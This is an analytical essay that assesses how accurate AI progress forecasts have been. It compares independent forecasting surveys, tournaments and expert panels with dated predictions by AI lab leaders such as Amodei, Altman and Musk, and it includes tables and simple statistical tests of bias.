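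The panels look less effective when Chile's official forecasts are compared with those of private economists. In 14 one-year growth forecasts in Frankel and Schreger's 2016 data, the government was too high by an average of 0.35 percentage points. Its forecasts were 0.26 points above the private ones, a larger gap than the average for all countries. Its budget forecasts were too low by 0.86% of GDP, but the private ones were too low by 0.94%. The budget results apparently surprised both groups, perhaps because copper prices rose, so the low official forecasts are not good evidence that the panels made the government more cautious.

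A forecaster's independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Frankel and Schreger cite Merola and Pérez, who found that the European Commission's budget forecasts were no better than those of national governments and had similar political biases. Politicians can also manipulate the assumptions a forecaster has to use. The US Congressional Budget Office has to assume that temporary tax cuts will end on schedule, and Frankel describes how politicians gave tax cuts an expiry date while openly planning to extend them. An outside body that forecasts AI progress could have the same problem if the labs supply its assumptions.

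### Testing for the same pattern in AI

If AI labs behave like these institutions, their forecasts should differ most from independent ones when the event is distant, when the company has a lot to gain, and when the result is hard to check. A researcher could test this with one regression:

gap = *a* + *b* × horizon + *c* × stake + *d* × difficulty + *f* × (stake × difficulty) + *e*

The gap is the number of months by which the lab's date is earlier than the independent one. The stake could be 1 in the six months before the company raises money and 0 at other times. Difficulty could be how many of the coding sheet's four fields the company left blank: deadline, probability, resolution rule and who resolves. A positive *f* would mean that the stake has a bigger effect when the forecast is harder to check, which would match Rogers and Stocken's result for distressed companies.

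The researcher has to decide in advance which direction each stake should push the forecast. A lab seeking investors has reason to predict fast progress. The same lab may have reason to predict slower progress toward a capability threshold if its safety policy requires expensive precautions once a model reaches it. The researcher could then look for an unusual number of forecasts just below the threshold, as in the euro area.

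The comparison with governments is weakest on access to information. Private economists can see most of the statistics that a finance ministry uses, but outsiders cannot see a lab's unreleased models. A lab that predicts faster progress than independent forecasters may know more than they do, and only outcomes can show whether the difference comes from knowledge or bias. Independent AI forecasters also read the labs' predictions, and some used to work at the labs. If they adopt part of a lab's optimism, the gap between their forecasts and the lab's will understate the lab's bias.

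Labs also choose when to make a prediction and what to predict, whereas governments have to forecast the same quantities every year. Company managers have more freedom than governments, and 62% of the companies in Rogers and Stocken's sample issued a forecast in only one of the five years. Cultured meat forecasts are the most like AI forecasts in this respect, but their record may be a poor guide to the direction of the labs' errors. All the wrong predictions about when cultured meat would reach the market were too early, while independent forecasters of AI in 2025 underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and growth in revenue.

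## How accurate have independent forecasters of AI been?

Outsiders' forecasts are a good benchmark for the labs' forecasts only if we know how outsiders tend to err. Since 2022, most outsiders have underestimated AI's performance on capability tests and AI companies' revenue. Their errors were more balanced before then. They have also overestimated public attention and AI use on some questions.

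### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median dates in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six were late. The only one outside the researchers' 90% range was beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not yet done, though they had been almost sure it would by then.

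That count mixes events that have happened with dates that have passed, but judging all 32 milestones on a single day gives a similar result. By the end of 2022, nine median dates had passed and ten milestones had happened.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast dates and none came later, and eight of the nine came before the researchers' 90% range began. These counts exaggerate any decline in accuracy. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered, including an AI's victory over professional poker players in 2019, and a single system, ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five more. No milestone could have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023.

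The researchers may not have had firm views about dates. The typical median date was three years later in the second survey than in the first, although the surveys were six years apart. Alexander suspects that people answer partly by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", whatever the current year is. How good forecasts made this way look will depend on when the breakthrough comes.

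Metaculus users had a mixed record in the same period. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 AI questions from the platform, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. These are the questions on which Prieto found that forecasters made opposite errors that cancelled out. Their overestimates of computing power may have little to do with AI, because one of the measures covered the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

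The Metaculus users were also not very accurate, despite prize money. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range, and higher scores to forecasts that put more probability near the outcome. The average score was 0.70 on the tournament's questions and 2.17 on all the platform's numerical questions. Either AI is unusually hard to forecast or users put less effort into these questions. Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

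### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 and paid them for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. The MATH benchmark contains competition mathematics problems, and the QuALITY benchmark tests understanding of long texts.

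| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities shows that the experts' forecasts implied a 0.2% chance of all four happening, or one in 500, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000. But all four depend on the same language models improving. If one cause produced them all, the implied chance of all four could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. In that case, the experts' record is unremarkable, but the superforecasters'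 is still hard to attribute to bad luck.

The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected faster technological progress in general, rather than because they had better judgement. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

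Most individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Still, tests of the labs' forecasts should include a trend line alongside the human forecasters, because it is not influenced by a stake in the outcome or by the labs' opinions.

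The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. Accuracy on benchmark questions is therefore little help in deciding whose forecast of advanced AI to trust. The tournament's one question directly about advanced AI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

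### The expert panel since 2025

LEAP is the best source of recent forecasts. Its 339 experts are highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in most surveys. LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose in spring 2026.

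The table compares the median expert's forecasts with results so far. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems, and the panel forecast how well AI would score on the hard ones. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
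| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early, and only 23% of them had expected a score of 90% or more by then. The public's median forecast was lower, at 50%. Todd, who is on the panel, expected faster progress than most and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025.

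The programming result is less certain because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The post reports that the 33% score came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which matched the experts' 2030 forecast almost as soon as they had made it. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points from chance alone. Todd reports 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, so the 14% forecast was clearly too low, but it's unclear by how much.

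When the survey opened, the panel knew that the longest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours. A forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than the experts, with a median of 3.5 hours. They also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, so superforecasters no longer always predict slower progress than experts.

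### People who work at AI companies

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, which suggests that working for an AI company does not make people expect much faster progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a separate group of AI company employees, along with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and also found that the groups differed little compared with the disagreement within each group. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year.

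The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between industry experts and others. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 of the 277 experts who answered worked in industry. Comparing their average forecast with that of the other 220 has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, and would often miss a smaller one. The industry category also covers more than the leading labs.

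Even so, the results suggest that any test should treat a lab's staff and leaders as separate groups. The heads of the leading labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario, the closest of three to what those leaders described, and 28% to a "slow" one in which AI hardly improves. (These are probabilities of what panelists will say in 2030 about progress by then.) If staff share the outsiders' views, a study of chief executives' public statements measures the executives' bias, not their staff's.

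### Famous unsolved problems

The largest error in timing concerns mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to VentureBeat, the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that a mathematics institute selected in 2000. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was about 2054, which was 29 years away. The expected wait had grown slightly despite another year of progress in AI.

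According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, more than 27 years before the median forecast date, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

A median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been, since some of them may have given a fair chance to an early date. LEAP collected probabilities, and its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An event with a 10% chance is not extraordinary. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027, partly because it seemed possible that AI would do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack original ideas.

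### Metaculus and prediction markets in 2025

Some independent forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. Metaculus users' early forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were too high on average, and their largest miss was on FrontierMath. A panel on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) shows a forecast of 64.7%, which was 24 points too high.

A small prediction market made the same mistake as Metaculus. On *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders put a 74% chance on scores above 45% and 12% on the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. The market had too few traders to represent prediction markets in general, and a result that was given a 12% chance is only mildly surprising.

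Some accurate forecasts are less impressive than they look. The Metaculus community forecast 95% on *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), and the result was 94.8%. But users could update their forecasts until the question closed on 1 January 2025, when the answer was practically known. A fair comparison with a lab has to use the platform's forecast from the day the lab made its prediction.

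### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known independent forecast to have overestimated the pace of AI progress. Its month-by-month scenario can be compared directly with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, actual progress fell roughly three months behind the scenario between April and December 2025.

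The individual predictions behind the aggregate varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, rather than in June as predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For time horizons, the grade depends on which forecast one uses. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress ran at 104% of the pace on a corrected version. A coder should grade the published graph, because that is what readers saw, and record the correction separately.

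The overall figure also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By August the team put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the change came from new data, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The authors had expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, since their median forecasts were later than its dates.

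In November, the comparison reversed on one important measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Slowing all the scenario's dates by a third in February would have made its forecast on this measure less accurate.

### Revenue, use and public concern

Outsiders have underestimated revenue more consistently than anything else. The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast for 2025 was about half the actual figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Forecasters may not keep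 underestimating revenue. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, but now thinks that could be too high.

Forecasts of AI use at work are harder to judge. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%, so the forecast was too low. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel had seen a starting figure of 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, use grew about 1.4-fold, while the panel had expected it to double, so the panel may have overestimated growth.

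Public concern about AI rose much less in 2025 than forecasters expected. Epoch AI found that some people gave high forecasts in the AI Digest survey because they expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention to AI, and its authors counted this as their largest error so far. They wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. The share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem can stay near zero while people become steadily more worried about it.

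Outsiders who underestimated what AI can do have not so far been too conservative about how quickly it would affect the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that AI agents for personal tasks, such as ordering food, would struggle to find many users in 2025.

### A lasting bias or one surprise?

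The direction of outsiders' errors has depended on when they made their forecasts. Forecasts from 2016 were balanced between too fast and too slow. Those from 2022 were too slow, mainly because language models improved so much soon afterwards. Forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 missed in both directions, and those from mid-2025 onwards were too slow again. Although dozens of questions have resolved, they perhaps reflect only two large shocks, the arrival of capable language models and the faster progress of 2025 and 2026. Two independent errors would go in the same direction half the time by chance, so these two are weak evidence of systematic bias.

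Todd gives two explanations for the second shock. The first is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it produces errors in one direction whichever trend holds, so a run of such errors is not evidence of bad judgement. The second explanation is a real mistake. Todd treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it is more like a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who keeps making this mistake will underestimate progress on every new, difficult benchmark.

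Some evidence suggests that outside forecasters were slow to learn from their errors. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's results, which showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Two months later, LEAP's experts underestimated progress on programming problems. In the spring, AI almost reached the time horizon they predicted for the end of the year before they had finished answering. But the LEAP forecasts come from one panel and cover overlapping periods, so they are close to a single observation.

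Forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed also make independent forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A forecast of a record score in 2030 can be proved too low at any time before then, but can be proved too high only once 2030 is over. LEAP's experts also expect that by 2030 driverless cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, AI will use 7% of the country's electricity, and 15% of adults will turn to AI for companionship every day. If these forecasts overestimate the pace of change, that won't be known for four years. Epoch AI's comparison avoids this problem because every forecast in the AI Digest survey was for the end of 2025. In that survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

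LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026, made by a more carefully chosen panel, will allow a similar comparison in January 2027. Some cover benchmarks on which outside forecasters have already underestimated the pace of progress, so a fair score has to include every question with that date, including the less-noticed ones on hiring and data centres.

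## How have AI companies' own predictions turned out?

Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022. The leaders of AI labs have more often predicted too much too soon, but only a handful of their predictions that gave a date can be judged right or wrong. How biased these leaders look depends on whose predictions are included and on whether a prediction counts as correct if it came true only inside the company that made it.

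### Amodei on code

Amodei's prediction about code has the fullest record. In a March 2025 interview, he was more confident that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months ("I think we'll be there") than that it would write essentially all code in twelve, which he said only "may" happen (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and how to design it.

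The forecast implied a very fast change. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) before the launch of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. People have since given very different figures for Anthropic's own code:

| When | Who | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
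| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% "on many teams" |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% of merged code |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny of Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's share-sale filing | More than 90% of contributions |

The six-month period ended in September 2025. That autumn, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction, and the chatbot gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, the chatbot estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production.

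Amodei defended the prediction in October, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt drew partly on private conversations with employees and concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would have brought the company's total closer to 90%, but few people would understand the claim that way.

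Informal statements continued to give higher figures than official ones. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's "pretty much 100%" four months before Anthropic gave a figure of more than 80% in May. That figure doesn't strictly contradict Cherny, but a company that had passed 90% would probably have said so. Anthropic later reported more than 90% in its filing, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If the filing and the May figure measure the same thing, Amodei's prediction came true inside Anthropic between 15 and 19 months after he made it, whereas Greenblatt had estimated 9 to 15 months.

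A single miss like this is modest evidence. Greenblatt read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so about a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he considered failure slightly more than twice as likely as Amodei did.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't reliably show how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the filing, more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat too high.

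### Altman on agents

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger grades this prediction as a miss.

Altman's prediction is harder to date than Amodei's because Altman gave no threshold for "join" or "materially". Output per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, so Altman was arguably right about at least one company. The effect is much less visible for companies in general. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026.

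### Musk's moving date

In an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk said that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported this as a forecast for the end of 2025. *Smarter Than Elon* (Tangermann) quotes a looser answer from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026. Late in 2024, Musk again gave the end of 2025 as the date, according to Gizmodo.

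On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Within about three weeks, he was giving the date as the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

Musk's predicted date slipped by 24 months in the 29 months between the first interview and the August post. That alone does not prove bias, since a rational forecaster's date can slip just as fast. The two predictions also describe different events. Being smarter than any one human sounds like a claim about general intelligence, while the newer prediction covers every digital task but no physical work.

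Elon Musk's predicted dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. In 2022 he said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged that forecast. If 2029 turns out to be right, his earliest forecast will have been more accurate than the one he made two years later with more information.

Musk's predictions on other subjects have a similar record. *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), from the satirical website MuskOmeter, lists 8 that came true on time, 14 that came true late and 46 that failed. The late ones took about twice as long as he had promised. That ratio understates his optimism because it excludes predictions that never came true. However, a site that makes fun of Musk is unlikely to have collected his predictions evenhandedly.

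### Correct calls and cautious ones

In the March 2025 interview Amodei also said that Anthropic "may actually hit" ASL-3 that year, the level in its safety policy for models that could let an unskilled person do work on biological or similar weapons that now takes expert training. Two months later Anthropic released Claude 4, which Contrary Research describes as the first model family to require Level 3 safeguards. The prediction was right, but Anthropic decides the level itself, and it introduced the safeguards as a precaution before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

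The forecast that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025, is a more impressive success, but AI Forecast Ledger credits it to Yudkowsky, not to a lab leader. Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. According to Gizmodo, experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had expected AI to win gold in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035.

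Lab leaders have sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. Altman told an interviewer around the start of September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was coming soon, and that he now thought it might be. He gave no date on either occasion, so nobody can calculate the error. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but that he might not have predicted its particular progress in coding.

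The labs have also made numerical forecasts from small training runs. Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured how models improve with more data and computing power when a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train. They predicted that the trends would continue to $100 million and beyond. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final training loss, a measure of error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts are precise and made before the result is known, but they don't cover when a model will be able to do a particular job. Labs can also choose which forecasts to publish.

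Amodei also remembers predicting around 2019 that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people code and hold humanlike conversations. All of this happened roughly on time. However, a memory of a successful prediction is weaker evidence than a dated record, because people rarely bring up the predictions they got wrong.

### Revenue projections

Revenue should be ideal for testing bias, since companies project it every year and later report actual revenue in the same units. But labs usually share their projections privately with investors, so outsiders see only what leaks. According to news reports in February 2025, Anthropic projected 2027 revenue of about $12 billion in its base case and up to $34.5 billion in its most optimistic case.

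Official results were also scarce until October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. The filing disclosed its finances in full for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That six-month total exceeded Anthropic's base case for all of 2027. Doubled to give an annual rate of $32.6 billion, it was already close to the optimistic case.

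Anthropic's forecast greatly underestimated revenue growth. But independent forecasters also underestimated AI revenue, so most of the error probably came from growth that surprised people both inside and outside the company. Testing for a bias specific to Anthropic would require an outside forecast of the same quantity, made in the same month.

### How biased were the leaders?

The table below lists lab leaders' predictions whose deadlines have passed, all scored as of 5 December 2026. Amodei made his three in the March 2025 interview, Altman's comes from his blog, and Musk's come from the interview with Tangen and a later post. The predicted wait runs to the last date the speaker's words allow. Where only the month of an outcome is known, the actual wait runs to the end of that month. A plus sign means the event had not happened by the scoring date, so the actual wait and the delay are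 minimums.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Predicted wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | 6 | 21+ | 15+ |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | Mar 2025 | Mar 2026 | 12 | 21+ | 9+ |
| Amodei: a model may reach ASL-3 | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce | Jan 2025 | Dec 2025 | 12 | 23+ | 11+ |
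| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | Apr 2024 | Dec 2025 | 21 | 32+ | 11+ |
| Musk: the same, repeated | Late 2024 | Dec 2025 | 12 | 23+ | 11+ |
| Average | | | 12.2 | 20.5+ | 8.3+ |

Under this strict reading, the claims about code and agents must hold across the economy. It assumes that they still do not hold, which is uncertain for code because The Information's industry figures date from 2025.

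On this reading, the predictions were too fast by at least 8.3 months on average. The total actual wait divided by the total predicted wait is 123/73, so the events took at least 1.7 times as long as the leaders said. Five of the six came late, for which the sign test gives a p-value of

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 22%

Only six out of six would have been significant at the 5% level.

Other reasonable choices give different results:

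| Version | Late | Average delay (months) | Actual wait / predicted wait | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, strict reading | 5 of 6 | 8.3+ | 1.7+ | 22% |
| Without Musk | 3 of 4 | 7.0+ | 1.7+ | 63% |
| Repeated claims merged | 3 of 4 | 7.5+ | 1.6+ | 63% |
| True once official lab figures show it | 5 of 6 | 7.2+ | 1.6+ | 22% |
| True once insiders say so | 3 of 6 | 3.2+ | 1.3+ | 100% |
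| Without Musk, merged, official lab figures | 2 of 3 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 100% |

Leaving out Musk's predictions barely changes the average, because Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code has the longest delay relative to its deadline. Merging repeated claims leaves Musk's first statement and the earlier of Amodei's two code milestones.

Official figures from inside the labs shorten some of the delays, but the predictions are still late. They put Amodei's 90% at September 2026, 13 months late. If the eightfold rise in merged code counts as a material change in output, Altman's prediction came true six months late. Amodei's second prediction remains unfulfilled by these figures, because "more than 90%" is not quite "essentially all".

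The result changes most if insiders' own statements are enough to show that a prediction came true, so whether the leaders look biased depends partly on whether one believes their colleagues. If Cherny's "pretty much 100%" is accepted, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true five months late, and his prediction that it would write essentially all code came true a month early. Altman's prediction came true on time if the rise in output at Anthropic during 2025 counts. Half of the predictions are then on time, and Musk's predictions account for most of the remaining delay.

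Every version has a positive average delay, but none is close to statistically significant. Even the 22% probably overstates the evidence, because the six predictions are not independent. Amodei made three of them in one conversation, and Musk made two about the same event. Three of the six also use the word "may", which can be compatible with a probability well below 50%. The other three were all late, but if early and late misses were equally likely, three misses would all fall on the same side 25% of the time.

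The choice of predictions also affects the results. People remember predictions like Amodei's because they seemed to fail, and short deadlines are the first to expire. Adding two different kinds of predictions that were met or exceeded, OpenAI's goal of a research intern and Anthropic's revenue projection, would make five of eight too early, and the sign test would give a p-value of 0.73. However, the average delay will grow while the strict claims remain unfulfilled. If Musk's latest date of the end of 2027 is correct, his two predictions will each have been 24 months late, which would raise the average delay for all six to almost 13 months.

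### Two verdicts on the leaders

Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that company leaders mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, but "only a little" faster, while almost everyone else predicted slower progress. Todd thinks a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The table broadly supports this rule. At a ratio of 1.7, an event predicted in six months takes about ten, and Amodei's 90% arrived inside Anthropic close to the 18-month limit. But the rule is generous because it allows events to take up to three times as long as predicted. Under it, Musk's first prediction would not count as wrong until July 2029. The rule is also less reassuring for distant events, since tripling a six-month forecast adds one year while tripling a four-year forecast adds eight, a large error for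 a government planning around it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that when a prediction failed, Musk quietly replaced its date with a later one. He also argues that Musk's errors "invariably" go in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on both the old prediction and the new one, and says Musk never replied. He accuses journalists of repeating such claims without checking the speaker's record, and says they often go as easy on Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

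Marcus is right about the direction of the errors in Musk's settled AI predictions, and the press could easily have checked this. His evidence about the other leaders is thinner. For example, he criticizes Altman for saying in 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. That claim may have been exaggerated, but it described an existing product and was not a forecast.

Marcus has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, he doubted that AI would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work on its own in the next few years. According to Todd, Marcus also called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make breakthroughs in mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Someone who discounted every industry forecast as heavily as Marcus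 does would not have expected that progress.

The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Todd finds that the leaders' predictions were usually only months too early. Marcus looks mainly at one speaker and at whether he admits his mistakes. A forecaster whose predictions are only slightly early on average can still mislead people by replacing each missed date with a new one without acknowledging the miss.

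### Long-range claims that are still open

The most important predictions by lab leaders have not reached their deadlines. Besides Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI and OpenAI's target of an automated researcher, they include:

| Prediction | Made | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI may do most or all software engineering | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | January 2025 | December 2027 |
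| Anthropic: AI could do tasks that take a skilled person weeks | 2026 | December 2027 |
| Musk: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Altman: AGI "probably" arrives during Trump's term | Early 2025 | January 2029 |
| Amodei: AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2025 | March 2029 |
| Musk: AGI | May 2022 | 2029 |
| Musk: AI more intelligent than all humans combined | Late 2024 | 2030 |

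AI Forecast Ledger also lists two slower forecasts as pending. Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thought human-level AI was a decade away. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, both may prove too slow.

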